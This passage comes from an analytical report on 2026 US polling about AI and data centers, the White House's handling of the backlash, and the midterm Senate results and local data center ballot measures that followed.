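Republicans and Democrats differed least on hacking and job losses, which majorities in both parties saw as high risks. More than half of people at every income level also saw a high risk of job losses. The parties disagreed most about inequality, with a 30-point gap. Views on inequality varied little by income, so the disagreement seems to have been more about politics than people's own finances.

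ABC points out that about as many Americans saw a high risk of AI causing human extinction (33%) as saw a big chance of it making everyday tasks easier. The comparison is a little misleading, because "high risk" and "big chance" don't mean the same thing. Someone might well call a 5% chance of extinction a high risk because the outcome would be so terrible, but they wouldn't call a 5% chance of easier chores a big chance. So the 33% figure doesn't mean that a third of Americans expected AI to wipe out humanity.

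Only 13% of respondents saw a big chance of AI creating many new jobs, and 52% saw little or no chance, as did 42% of Republicans. This was bad news for the White House, which had presented AI as a source of work for electricians and technicians. These questions were about AI in general, though, and people seem to have judged data centers separately. In Pew's August survey, only 24% said data centers were mostly bad for local jobs. A voter could believe that a data center would bring construction work to the county and that the AI it runs would eliminate office jobs elsewhere.

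The administration's other main argument was the race with China. In the poll, 30% of Americans, and 41% of Republicans, saw a big chance that AI's growth would lead to US dominance of the technology. The question measured expectations, so it doesn't show how many people wanted the country to win that race or would accept a data center nearby to help it win.

### Regulation and Trump's handling of AI

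Two-thirds of Americans, including 80% of Democrats, 66% of independents and 54% of Republicans, said the federal government was not doing enough to regulate AI. Another 22% said it was doing about the right amount. The result is awkward for the administration, which had spent the previous year trying to override state AI laws, though people who want more regulation may disagree about what it should cover.

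Trump, who had called warnings about AI a "hoax", had recently offered a voluntary alternative. On 29 September, ten days before the interviews began, he met technology executives at the White House, including Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. According to ABC News, he said afterwards that they had signed a "constitution" to police themselves.

The meeting does not appear to have reassured many people. In June and July, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 68% of respondents thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, the same as in the spring. The figure in the October poll was nearly identical, although the pollsters worded their questions differently.

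In the poll, 30% of respondents approved of how Trump was handling AI, and two-thirds disapproved. Disapproval was 92% among Democrats and 75% among independents. The Associated Press and NORC had reported almost the same level of overall disapproval earlier that month.

Republicans' approval of Trump's handling of AI varied with how closely they identified with him. About six in ten were MAGA Republicans, who tell pollsters that they identify with his political movement, and 80% of them approved. Among other Republicans, 49% approved and 50% disapproved. Combining the two groups suggests that about two-thirds of all Republicans approved. A president can usually expect more support from his own party, and Republican candidates in close races risked defeat if they lost many of those who did not approve.

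### Which party people trusted on AI

Ipsos asked half the sample which party would do a better job of handling AI. The most common answer was neither, at 49%. Another 26% chose the Democrats, 19% the Republicans and 6% both equally.

Ipsos asked the same question about 12 other subjects, and the comparison is revealing. The table shows some of the results.

| Subject | Democrats | Republicans | Both equally | Neither |
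| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Healthcare | 44% | 21% | 4% | 30% |
| Education and schools | 41% | 27% | 8% | 24% |
| The cost of living | 38% | 24% | 4% | 34% |
| The economy | 37% | 28% | 5% | 29% |
| Immigration | 37% | 35% | 4% | 24% |
| Reducing corruption in government | 32% | 23% | 4% | 41% |
| Crime | 30% | 35% | 9% | 25% |
| AI | 26% | 19% | 6% | 49% |

Both parties got their lowest score of the 13 subjects on AI. More people chose "neither" on AI than on any other subject, even corruption. This may be partly because AI was a newer issue on which the parties did not have clear positions, and partly because politicians in both parties had welcomed data centers before turning against them. Boudreau also found that many Americans trusted neither party to handle AI or data centers.

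Democrats led by 7 points on AI. The margin of error on that lead is about 4 points for half the sample, so the lead was probably real. ABC News reports that Americans had been roughly split in April. For that poll, Ipsos (2026) interviewed 2,560 adults and again put some questions to half of them. If AI was one of those questions, the two leads would have to differ by more than about 5 points to show with confidence that opinion had moved. A change from an exact tie to 7 points would be large enough, but a change from a 3-point lead to 7 would not.

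Democrats led by 14 points on the cost of living, twice their lead on AI. Democratic candidates who blamed data centers for electricity bills, as Brown did in Ohio, were therefore shifting the debate to an issue on which their party already had a larger advantage.

### New data centers

Sixty-six percent of Americans opposed building new data centers in the United States, and 30% supported it. Opposition rose to 72% when Ipsos asked people about a new data center in their own community.

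The 6-point difference was smaller than in some earlier polls. In April, Change Research found that opposition to building data centers locally was 12 points higher than opposition to building them nationally. If the gap did narrow, fewer people supported building data centers elsewhere while opposing them near their own homes. The smaller difference could also be due to wording, since the two firms asked different questions.

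ABC News reports majorities against a local data center in all the main political, age and geographic groups:

| Group | Oppose a new data center in their community |
| --- | --- |
| All adults | 72% |
| Democrats | 81% |
| Independents | 76% |
| Republicans | 58% |
| Under 30 | 80% |
| 65 and over | 69% |
| Rural | 78% |
| Suburban | 72% |
| Urban | 69% |

The share of Republicans who opposed a data center in their community mattered most for the campaign, and it is much more certain than the party's split on whether AI is good for society. Even if only half the sample answered, making the margin of error about 5 points, that share was at least 53%. A Republican candidate who wanted to stop or slow local construction probably agreed with most of the party's voters.

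Rural opposition was 9 points higher than urban opposition, and ABC notes that city residents are much less likely to face a data center nearby. But relatively few Americans live in rural areas, so the rural figure has a larger margin of error than the others.

Support for building data centers nationally, which Trump wanted, was highest among MAGA Republicans, at 53%. Of this group, 80% approved of Trump's handling of AI, so at least 27% approved of it without supporting new data centers. The margin of error for a group this small is at least 4 points, so the true share of MAGA Republicans who supported more building may not have been a majority.

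This helps explain why candidates such as Rogers could promise to stand with Trump and also ask for a pause on data centers. Many of the president's supporters seem to have held both views. A candidate who opposed data centers might have lost some votes among the 53%, but Trump had made that less likely by saying in August that he did not mind Republicans disagreeing with him.

Some people opposed data centers for reasons other than dislike of AI. While 57% called AI bad for society, 72% opposed a data center in their community, so at least 15% of Americans opposed a local data center without calling AI bad. Among Republicans the figure was at least 11%. Electricity bills, water, noise and farmland are likely reasons, but ABC did not report a question asking these people why.

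Opposition was also very close to the 71% that Gallup found in March, even though several pollsters recorded a steep rise between spring and summer. Almost nobody was undecided in Gallup's poll, so its 71% may already have included people who only leaned against data centers, leaving less room for the figure to rise. Measuring how opinion was changing would require a second poll with the October questions.

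### What the poll could not show about the election

The AI and data center results describe all adults, many of whom do not vote. Ipsos interviewed 2,545 people, of whom 2,032 were registered to vote. Of those registered voters, 63% said they were absolutely certain to vote and another 2% had already voted. Some 31% were following the midterms very or extremely closely, while 39% were not following them closely.

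Including unregistered people, about a fifth of those interviewed, probably makes little difference to the main data center result. Even if all of them opposed new data centers, about 57% of registered voters would also have had to oppose them for overall opposition to reach 66%, though weighting could change that figure slightly. The same calculation for the view that AI is bad for society gives only 46%, so that majority is less certain among registered voters. However, the true difference between registered and unregistered people was almost certainly much smaller than in this extreme case.

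Midterm voters are also older than the population as a whole, and opposition to a local data center was 11 points lower among people aged 65 and over than among those under 30. Voters may therefore have been a little less opposed than adults in general, but not by enough to change the overall finding.

The poll is much less informative about individual states. Ohio has about 3.5% of the US population and Michigan about 3%, so a national sample of this size would include roughly 90 people from Ohio and 75 from Michigan. The margin of error for groups that small is at least 10 points before allowing for weighting, which is far too large to measure a close Senate race or compare opinion in the two states. Ohio and Michigan residents had also seen many more local disputes over data centers than people in some other states, so the national average might not reflect their opinions well.

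Widespread opposition also does not show how many people voted because of data centers. ABC News called data centers "a key issue" in the midterms but gave no figure for how much they mattered to people's votes. In Boudreau's September survey, only 16% of Americans named AI as a policy priority, more than twice the share in December but far below the shares that named the cost of living or jobs.

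Three days before publishing the AI results, ABC News released the same poll's election findings in *Democrats lead Republicans in House vote choice* (2026). Its headline and subtitle emphasized Trump's record-low approval rating and the cost of household purchases. At least half of Americans called each category of purchase in the poll unaffordable. Someone angry about these issues could have voted Democratic without thinking about data centers.

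Democrats led the House vote by 52% to 44% among likely voters. Ipsos calculated this by giving each registered voter a probability of voting. Among all registered voters, the Democratic lead was 8 points, compared with 5 in April. The margin of error on that change is about 6 points, so the increase could be due to chance. Ipsos also found that 59% of adults wanted Democrats to control the next Congress as a check on Trump, while 35% wanted Republicans to control it and support his agenda. Opposition to Trump was a major part of the Democrats' appeal, and data centers were at most one reason for that appeal.

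The poll came too late to have caused the Republicans' change of position. Husted turned against Ohio's tax exemption in July, and Rogers called for a moratorium on 20 August, seven weeks before Ipsos began interviewing and two months before ABC published the results. Candidates and party strategists were responding to earlier public polls, private polling and local disputes. By October, voters had seen tens of millions of dollars' worth of ads that mentioned data centers, many of them hostile, so the campaign may have increased the opposition that Ipsos measured.

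## Kyle Kondik's claim that the White House misread the public

Kyle Kondik, an election analyst at the University of Virginia Center for Politics, said during the 2026 campaign that the White House had misread the public on data centers. He co-edits *Sabato's Crystal Ball*, the center's election newsletter, which rates races for Congress and governor.

Kondik studies elections, not AI or energy policy, and he has not been quick to see openings for Democrats in Ohio. He wrote "No, Ohio is Not in Play" for Politico Magazine in 2023 (Kondik, 2026), the year before Trump won the state for a third time.

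When the White House published its AI plan in July 2025, voters were about evenly divided over having a data center nearby, so it was not misreading the public then. A fairer test of Kondik's claim is how Trump and his officials responded in the summer and autumn of 2026, after opinion had turned. They could have misread the public at that point by failing to notice the opposition or by mistaking its cause.

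### What the White House said

On 19 August, the day Axios published the Republican memo about Ohio, Trump defended data centers at a White House event on cryptocurrency. According to the Daily Beast, he warned that communities that turned one down would be "left behind because there are plenty of places that want it". He also said that day that data centers needed some help with public relations. Kyrylenko (2026), in *Data Centers Become a Midterm Liability as Trump Keeps Pushing Them*, took this to mean that the public did not understand how good they were. She was writing for The New American, a right-wing magazine, so this criticism did not come only from Trump's usual opponents.

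Trump's post about communities ending up "backwards and poor" followed on 31 August. Lumetta reports in *Data Center Backlash Becomes September Surprise* that he also promised "far lower taxes and jobs all over the place" and ended with "let Data Reign". The tax claim has some basis. Officials in Loudoun County, Virginia, expect data centers to provide 45% of local tax revenue, or about $1.3 billion, though the county has an unusually large number of them.

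Vice President JD Vance, who was talking to reporters when the post appeared, sounded more sympathetic. He said "probably 99%" of the backlash came from areas where data centers raised electricity costs, and that a data center should put power back into the grid. He then flew to Michigan to campaign for Republicans including Mike Rogers, despite Rogers's call for a moratorium.

Most of the Republicans who had changed position avoided a public argument with the president. The campaigns of Rogers, Ken Paxton, Greg Abbott and Stacy Garrity did not answer questions about the post, according to NOTUS's *Trump's Call to 'Let Data Reign' Clashes with Republicans' Caution*. But Darren Bailey, the Republican candidate for governor of Illinois, said he and Trump "don't see eye to eye on this issue" and that data centers were threatening farmland and straining the grid.

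On 14 September, Trump phoned Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, during a summit. *Trump calls Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang during summit* (Compton, 2026) reports that he dismissed warnings that AI could threaten humanity as a "hoax". He blamed China and politicians for the fears and called data centers "the oil of the next 20 to 25 years", according to The Jerusalem Post's *'China, Democrats hoax'*. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reports that by the next morning he was also alleging a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers. He said that he himself was enough of a guardrail against rogue AI.

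Some of those warnings came from the people building AI. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives* that Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei had called that month for leading companies to slow down. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman wanted to give safety measures time to catch up. Huang and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had played down the danger.

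Amodei, Musk, Huang, Zuckerberg and the heads of Google and Microsoft attended the White House lunch on 29 September, as did Vance, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Speaker Mike Johnson. Trump then announced a voluntary accord that would include internal and external reviews of AI, and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". At the launch of a government chatbot the same day, he promised never to "stifle" a technology that he said would be bigger than the industrial revolution. He had also said that the United States "rejects" any global attempt to regulate AI, according to ABC News' *Top AI leaders to meet with Trump at White House* (2026).

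The accord did not address the problem dividing towns in Michigan and Ohio, since reviewing an AI model would not lower anyone's electricity bill or give a township more say over a rezoning. The accord was also the second voluntary agreement in seven months, and opposition had kept growing after the first, the Ratepayer Protection Pledge.

### Whether the White House misjudged opinion

The White House clearly knew that many people objected to data centers. Axios reported in August that the administration knew it had a serious political problem and had acted earlier in the year to address the biggest grievance. The ratepayer pledge makes little sense unless someone there thought electricity bills were hurting the administration's cause.

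Other early signs appear in a Politico article from February, reposted by Viral Trends Report (2026). Ron DeSantis, Florida's conservative governor, had introduced a "bill of rights" for consumers and residents in 2025. In Politico's poll on the drawbacks of data centers, the most common complaint was higher electricity bills (29%), followed by a greater risk of blackouts (24%) and costs to taxpayers (23%). The pledge therefore dealt with the poll's top complaint.

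Trump's own pollster, Tony Fabrizio, also recognized the problem. On 15 September, a day after Trump's call to Huang, Isenstadt (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Fabrizio was advising Republican candidates to emphasize the conditions they would put on data center development. This advice was meant for candidates, so it does not prove that Trump had accepted it, but it is hard to argue that nobody around the president understood the polls.

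Trump already had a message that fit this advice. Semafor's *Republicans scramble to remake their stance on data centers* points out that candidates who wanted "guardrails" instead of a moratorium were in line with the White House's ratepayer pledge. Trump could have spent September promising that companies would pay their own way. He instead used his post of 31 August and his call to Huang to promote the wealth that data centers would bring and attack their opponents' motives.

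Kondik's claim is more convincing as a criticism of how the White House explained the opposition. If data centers mainly had a public relations problem, hearing about the benefits should have made people more favorable. Lumetta cites an Echelon Insights poll that gives this idea some support. About 52% of respondents said local governments should ban data centers, but that fell to 34% when the question described data centers that paid taxes to fund schools, funded property tax cuts and invested in local water projects.

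The 18-point drop shows that many opponents were open to persuasion. But the question described specific things companies would do for a community, and someone who accepts a data center on those terms may still reject one whose owner has only advertised the benefits. The result supports Fabrizio's advice about conditions more than it supports Trump's view that the industry needed better publicity.

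Vance came closer to the public's concerns, but he probably blamed electricity bills too much. Gallup had found that far more opponents cited the resources data centers use than the cost to households. Most opponents in the Milltown poll knew of no data center near their home, so areas where one had raised bills can't account for 99% of the backlash.

His solution would also have taken too long to help Republicans in 2026. A data center can put power back into the grid only if its owner builds more generating capacity than the center uses. Fortune (2026) points out that building a power plant takes a long time, and candidates were already facing angry voters.

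Trump's claim about Chinese influence had a small basis in fact. On 27 August, the safety team at X, Musk's social media company, identified a Chinese bot farm that had stirred up anger about data centers. Lumetta reports that the bot farm involved 200,000 accounts, but only 200 of them posted about data centers consistently. That is far too few to explain why most of the public opposes data centers, and pollsters had recorded a steep rise in opposition months before X announced its finding.

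Some Republicans thought Trump's tone was making things worse. Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling company Cygnal, asked whether telling someone they are wrong has ever improved a relationship. He wanted the White House to adopt a "compassionate tone" and "strict guardrails, not voluntary pledges". As a pollster for Republicans, he had no obvious reason to exaggerate the president's mistakes.

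Other observers reached conclusions close to Kondik's. Trump missed a populist movement he might have seized on when he was younger, according to an analysis described in Raw Story's *Trump put himself in an 'unusual position' after he overlooked 'groundswell'* (2026). In *Trump Forgot How to Do Politics*, Shephard (2026) argued that the president was defending data centers "to the hilt" while most of the country recoiled. ABC News' *Trump breaks with many Republican midterm candidates, voters on key tech issues* (2026) also presents him as out of step with his party's voters. The agreement among these writers is weaker evidence than it looks because they had all seen much the same polls, which showed that Trump's position was unpopular but not whether he knew it.

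The White House also has a reasonable defense. Strategists in both parties told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the issue was moving unusually fast, and a government can't rewrite its energy policy every time a poll changes. Presidents rarely admit in public that voters dislike their plans, so Trump may have been trying to change people's minds rather than describing what he thought they believed.

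The issue may also have mattered too little to justify a change of policy. Mark Weaver, a Republican consultant in Ohio, told Lumetta that data centers still ranked low among the issues that would decide people's votes. Even Buchanan doubted that people would vote because they were for or against data centers, though he thought voters wanted politicians to listen to them. If both men were right, the White House could have badly misread public opinion without losing many votes over it.

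### Competition with China

The administration may have understood the public well enough and decided that building data centers mattered more. Its July 2025 AI plan presented them as part of a race with China, at a time when they were far less unpopular. The administration made the same argument a year later, when Kathy Hochul imposed a moratorium in New York. A White House official accused Democrats of wanting to "weaken America's competitive edge over China in the AI race", according to Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026). The official added that Hochul should adopt Trump's energy agenda if she was serious about lowering costs.

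Trump was willing to let Republican candidates oppose data centers while he kept his own policy, which fits well with the explanation that he considered data centers unpopular but necessary. If he had thought voters liked them, he would have had no reason to release candidates from defending them.

James Henson, who directs the Texas Politics Project at the University of Texas at Austin, told Fortune that the White House seemed "tone deaf at best" and at worst "indifferent to the interest of other Republican candidates". Kondik's claim matches the first description. The second would mean that the White House saw the danger and left candidates to deal with it. Trump could not run for another term, so he had less to lose personally than Husted or Rogers, although a Democratic Congress would make the rest of his presidency harder.

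Competition with China does not explain Trump's way of arguing, though. The White House needed local governments' cooperation to get data centers built quickly. Telling residents that they wanted to be "backwards and poor" was unlikely to make it easier for a county commissioner to vote for a project. An administration worried above all about China had good reason to find out what residents wanted in return for accepting one.

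Trump also weakened the case for urgency on 29 September, when he said of AI that "we're leading by a lot". A country that far ahead could presumably keep its lead through a one-year pause in Michigan. New York and many towns had already imposed such pauses by then, which would undercut any reply that the lead existed because nobody had. Trump also talked at least as much about jobs, taxes and wealth as about China.

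### What Trump's supporters wanted

Trump may instead have been listening to his base. Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026) gives the main results of a poll on AI development and nearby data centers that CNBC reported on 24 October. Nearly 55% of MAGA supporters wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress worked on regulations, and 27% wanted a pause.

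They were much less enthusiastic about living near the buildings that AI needs:

| Group | Support a data center nearby | Oppose | Neither or unsure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MAGA supporters | 29% | 40% | 31% |
| All voters | 13% | 63% | 24% |
| Democrats | 4% | 80% | 16% |

For MAGA supporters, "nearby" meant within ten miles of home, which covers around 11 times the area within the three miles that Politico's pollster asked about. Someone living ten miles from a data center might not see or hear it, so these answers probably reflect more than concern about noise or an ugly view.

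Among MAGA supporters, 55% wanted AI development to continue and only 29% supported a data center within ten miles, so at least 26% wanted development to continue but did not support a data center that close.

Political Wire does not give the sample size, so the margin of error is unknown. In a simple random sample, the 11-point gap between opposition and support among MAGA supporters would exceed its margin of error if the pollster interviewed at least 215 of them. The 28-point gap on AI development would require fewer than 40 interviews to exceed its margin of error.

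The October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos supports part of this explanation. Trump's promise never to stifle AI was closer to the views of his most loyal supporters than to those of other voters. Most MAGA Republicans approved of his handling of AI, and about half supported building more data centers nationally. If Trump paid attention mainly to these voters, he could easily have concluded that his policy was politically safe.

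But they did not clearly support the policy he was defending. The option that 55% chose assumed that Congress was working on regulations, while Trump was praising companies for policing themselves. His 31 August post was aimed at communities that did not want data centers, and more MAGA supporters opposed a data center nearby than supported one. If he was listening to his base, he seems to have noticed its enthusiasm for AI but not its doubts about data centers.

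Among MAGA supporters, Trump's most loyal voters, 31% took neither side on a policy he had promoted for more than a year. This suggests that he still had room to persuade people. Many of these undecided supporters might have accepted a nearby data center on good terms.

Republican candidates also needed voters who weren't MAGA supporters. Among all Republicans and people who leaned Republican, 24% supported a nearby data center. If MAGA supporters made up 50–60% of that group, support among the rest was about 17–19%. In a close Senate race, a candidate who followed the president would have been defending a position that few of them shared.

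Some conservative activists openly opposed Trump on data centers. Axios described a dispute between his circle and activists with ties to the Tea Party, a conservative movement against government spending and taxes that began in 2009. These activists came from the part of the Republican Party that usually supported him most strongly, so he could not assume that only Democrats would campaign against his policy.

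CNBC's poll came too late to guide what Trump did in August or September. It shows what his supporters thought near the end of the campaign, but they may have thought differently when he chose his policy in 2025. It seems that the White House knew data centers were unpopular but misjudged why, and that concern about China and support for AI among Trump's base gave it reasons to carry on anyway.

### How Kondik explained his Senate ratings

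Kondik's criticism of the White House does not mean he thought data centers were deciding Senate races. He and Coleman moved Ohio to Toss-up on 11 June, about a month before Sherrod Brown began running television ads about them. In *The Senate*, Kondik said the week's changes had more to do with "macro-level, big picture political factors" than with events in particular states. He pointed to Trump's poor approval rating, polls of the Senate races and polls on which party people wanted to control the House.

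He added that these conditions had hardly changed in months, and that any change had hurt Republicans. He thought 2026 could be as bad for them as the 2018 midterms, when they lost the House, or worse. The same update moved North Carolina to Leans Democratic and Alaska to Toss-up. He wrote that Ohio and Alaska looked like even contests, although neither state was evenly divided.

Michigan was already a Toss-up in June. Kondik thought the race probably should have been leaning Democratic by then, but he had doubts about the quality of the party's eventual candidate. The *Crystal Ball* moved it to Leans Democratic on 22 September, about seven weeks after Abdul El-Sayed won the nomination. The rating changed even though Rogers had moved toward public opinion on data centers a month earlier by calling for a moratorium.

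The newsletter's overall Senate ratings also moved toward the Democrats:

| Senate seats | 11 June | 8 October |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least Leans Democratic | 47 | 49 |
| At least Leans Republican | 49 | 47 |
| Toss-up | 4 | 4 |
| Toss-ups Democrats needed for a majority | 4 | 2 |
| Toss-ups Republicans needed to keep control | 1 | 3 |

These counts include seats that were not up for election. The last two rows account for Vance's tie-breaking vote and are based on each party winning every seat leaning its way.

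The October update also moved Alaska's Senate race to Leans Democratic. Coleman, in *Four Rating Changes, Headlined by Alaska Senate Moving to Leans Democratic*, called it perhaps the most promising of the Democrats' targets in Republican states. He credited the party's candidate, Mary Peltola, a former congresswoman who he thought was the only Democrat able to make the race competitive. He also cited a New York Times/Siena University poll that showed her ahead 50% to 43%, after she had trailed by 2 points in June. Democrats' chances were therefore improving for reasons unrelated to data centers.

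Some Republicans shared Kondik's emphasis on the national picture. Several told NOTUS that Trump's low approval ratings were a bigger problem for the party than data center construction, and one thought Trump was right about data centers but had made the point clumsily. Shephard listed other causes of the party's trouble, including the trade war and the war in Iran, which began in late February and sharply raised energy prices. Democrats already led by more than 6 points in the RealClearPolitics average of House polls when Lumetta wrote about the backlash in early September.

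The national environment and data centers are hard to separate completely. A voter who disliked Trump's handling of AI might have told a pollster that he was doing a bad job overall, and Kondik would have counted that answer as part of the national environment. But Trump was already unpopular enough to make Ohio a Toss-up in June, before Brown had spent anything on data center ads.

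## What voters decided on 3 November

Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026. Jon Husted lost his Senate seat in Ohio, Mike Rogers lost in Michigan, and in South Carolina a Republican senator lost to a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Voters in ten states also answered local ballot questions about data centers, and nearly all of the results went against the industry.

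### Control of Congress

Democrats won at least 260 of the 435 House seats, up from 215 in 2024, with two still undecided on 5 December. They gained more than the roughly 40 seats they picked up in 2018, the year Kondik used for comparison in June. Democratic candidates received 56% of the national House vote and Republicans 42%. These shares are only a rough guide to opinion because some districts lack a Democratic or Republican candidate.

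The Senate result was more surprising. Democrats needed to gain four seats for a majority and gained nine, in Alaska, Iowa, Kansas, Maine, Mississippi, North Carolina, Ohio, South Carolina and Texas. They lost none of their own seats, so they will have 56 of the 100, including two independents who caucus with them. Trump won all of those states except Maine in 2024. The final ratings in Kondik's newsletter had Democrats reaching 53 seats, with Republicans narrowly favored in Iowa and South Carolina and more clearly favored in Mississippi.

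Neither Ohio nor Michigan decided control of the Senate. If Republicans had won both, Democrats would still have had 54 seats.

The new Democratic majorities take over in January and will run the committees, which can order company executives to testify. Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts said technology chiefs would need to "plant new forests for all of the subpoenas" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). Passing laws will be harder, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and Trump can veto them. The binding federal rules that Democrats preferred would need support from at least four Republican senators, and then either Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

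Two of the House Republicans who lost had tried to respond to voters' complaints about data centers. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) lists Gabe Evans of Colorado, who co-sponsored the House ratepayer bill, and Rob Bresnahan of Pennsylvania, who had defended his district when Trump said communities that reject data centers would end up poor.

The table compares four Senate results with Trump's 2024 lead in each state. It includes Texas because Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate, had supported Governor Greg Abbott's pause on new grid approvals.

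| State | Democrat | Republican | Democratic lead, 2026 | Trump's lead, 2024 | Change in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Michigan | El-Sayed 52.6% | Rogers 45.4% | 7.1 | 1.4 | 8.5 |
| Ohio | Brown 50.2% | Husted 44.9% | 5.3 | 11.2 | 16.5 |
| South Carolina | Andrews 51.1% | Graham 46.6% | 4.5 | 17.9 | 22.4 |
| Texas | Talarico 55.1% | Paxton 43.0% | 12.1 | 13.7 | 25.8 |

The leads are calculated from unrounded vote shares. The last column compares a presidential election with a Senate election, so it reflects different candidates and lower turnout as well as any change of mind among voters. The 2024 Senate races in Ohio and Michigan are a closer comparison, because one 2026 candidate in each state also ran in them.

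### Ohio

Sherrod Brown received 2,354,302 votes and Husted 2,104,029, a lead of about 250,000. A Libertarian and a left-wing independent shared the remaining 4.9% of the vote.

The race looked much closer on election night. CNN projected Brown as the winner when he led 48.5% to 46.6% with 88% of the estimated vote counted (Stevenson, 2026, *Sherrod Brown Beats Jon Husted, boosting Democrats’ Senate chances*). His lead nearly tripled as counties finished counting.

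Ohio certified its results on 4 December, the legal deadline. The VW Independent's *Election results officially certified by Secretary of State* (2026) reports that 4.7 million people voted, or 59.2% of those registered. It calls this a record, which can only mean a midterm record, since more people voted in 2024. County audits are continuing, so the totals could still change slightly. A recount in Lucas County added more than 2,500 missing votes and reversed the result of a state legislative race, but Brown's lead is about 100 times as large.

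In 2024 Brown lost his seat to Bernie Moreno by 50.1% to 46.5%. That Republican lead of 3.6 points became a Democratic lead of 5.3 in 2026, a swing of about 9 points. Turnout drops between a presidential election and a midterm, but the Republican vote fell much more than Brown's. Brown received about 297,000 fewer votes than in 2024, a drop of 11%, while the Republican total fell by about 753,000, or 26%.

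The term ends in January 2029, so Brown would have to run again in 2028 to stay in the Senate.

Amy Acton, a Democrat, beat Vivek Ramaswamy in the race for governor by about 5 points in the unofficial count (Dennison, 2026, *Final Unofficial Results in State and Federal Elections*). Democrats also won every other statewide executive office except auditor. Republicans had held all of these offices before the election.

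Ramaswamy's defeat means the halt to data center approvals he had promised will not happen. Acton, who won, had promised a "conditional moratorium", which would let some projects go ahead sooner than his plan. Both candidates wanted new restrictions, so the election was not a vote for or against data centers.

### Michigan

In Michigan's Senate race, Abdul El-Sayed beat Mike Rogers by 2,521,908 votes to 2,180,444, a lead of about 341,000. Michigan Public's *Abdul El-Sayed defeats Mike Rogers in Michigan U.S. Senate race* (2026) reported the result early on 4 November. Democrats already held the seat, so his win did not add to their nine gains. He is the first Muslim American elected to the Senate.

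His 7.1-point lead was nearly the same as in Mitchell's late October poll. Marist had him 2 points ahead, about 5 points too low but within its margin of error for a lead.

Rogers had lost Michigan's 2024 Senate race to Elissa Slotkin by about a third of a percentage point, so the swing to the Democrats was nearly 7 points, about 2 points less than in Ohio. Rogers had since called for a one-year moratorium, while Husted had not supported one, but comparing two states cannot show whether that made a difference.

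Michigan's Board of State Canvassers, which has equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats, certified the state's results on 23 November. The Michigan Secretary of State's *Michigan Board of State Canvassers certifies record-breaking 2026 General Election* (2026) puts turnout at more than 4.8 million, up from the previous midterm record of just over 4.5 million in 2022.

### South Carolina and "Data Center Darline"

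South Carolina was not expected to help decide control of the Senate. Lindsey Graham, its Republican senator for more than two decades, won renomination in June and died on 11 July. His sister, Darline Graham, took over the seat and became the Republican candidate after a special primary in August.

*Annie Andrews Beats Darline Graham, Delivering South Carolina Shock* (Silverman and Frank, 2026) says that Trump "personally appointed" Graham, but South Carolina's governor fills empty Senate seats. Trump backed her for the nomination and held a rally with her in Pendleton on 21 October, the day ABC News published its poll on AI and data centers.

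Graham's opponent, the pediatrician Annie Andrews, ran ads that called the senator "Data Center Darline" and portrayed her as the president's puppet, more concerned with promoting data centers than with lowering the cost of living. "Darline" is the correct spelling of Graham's first name, as in CBS News' *Annie Andrews wins South Carolina 2026 Senate election, flipping seat for Democrats* (2026), though Newsweek spells it "Darlene" in one place.

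Andrews could also point to Graham's support from the AI industry. Newsweek reports that Graham took in $4.5 million of AI money. It calls her both "the biggest recipient" and "one of the largest", and the second description is safer. The sum was large for someone who had been a candidate for less than four months.

Newsweek does not name the donors or say how the money reached her. Federal law bars companies from giving directly to candidates and limits a person to $3,500 per election, so raising $4.5 million for her campaign would have taken hundreds of people giving the maximum. Most of the money probably went to outside groups that supported Graham, which can accept unlimited amounts.

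Andrews won by 51.1% to 46.6%, a margin of about 92,000 votes. The Associated Press called the race for her on election night (Broderick 2026, *Democrat Annie Andrews notches upset win in South Carolina Senate race*). Lindsey Graham had won the seat by 10.3 points in 2020, so the margin swung nearly 15 points toward the Democrats. No Democrat had won a Senate election in South Carolina since 1998.

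### The local ballot measures

Only the local ballot measures let people vote on data centers alone, since candidates stand for many things at once. CNBC counted 41 of these measures in ten states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Ohio had 21 and Illinois had seven, according to Trapnell's *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (2026). The other eight states had the remaining 13.

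The measures asked for different things. Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), a guide to the votes, describes several types:

- A ban stops new data centers altogether, or those above a certain power limit.
- A zoning referendum asks whether a particular site can become a data center.
- Some measures concern a local government's agreement with a developer.
- A voter-approval rule requires a public vote before a data center can go ahead.
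- An advisory question asks for residents' opinion but does not bind officials.

A "yes" vote could therefore restrict data centers in one town and allow them in another. Ohio towns adopted bans by voting yes, while some Illinois communities voted down advisory questions that favored data centers. This makes it less likely that the results simply reflect a habit of voting no on unfamiliar proposals.

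Voters took the more restrictive side in 40 of the 41 measures. According to *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney 2026), the exception was Harwood, a small town north of Fargo, North Dakota. In August, the NRSC had recommended that Republicans support data centers only where local people had voted for them. Harwood's was the only one of the 41 votes that would have met that standard.

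Betz (2026) writes in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* that the measures passed "overwhelmingly". That is true of the number that passed, but the 40-to-1 count does not show how divided each town was, because it counts a measure that passed with 51% the same as one that passed with 80%.

Two of the Ohio measures show how much the rules can differ:

| Place | What voters approved | What a company could still build |
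| --- | --- | --- |
| Oregon, a suburb of Toledo | A ban on data centers using more than 25 megawatts | A smaller data center, if it gets the usual approvals |
| Upper Sandusky, a small city in rural Wyandot County | An outright ban | No data center within the city |

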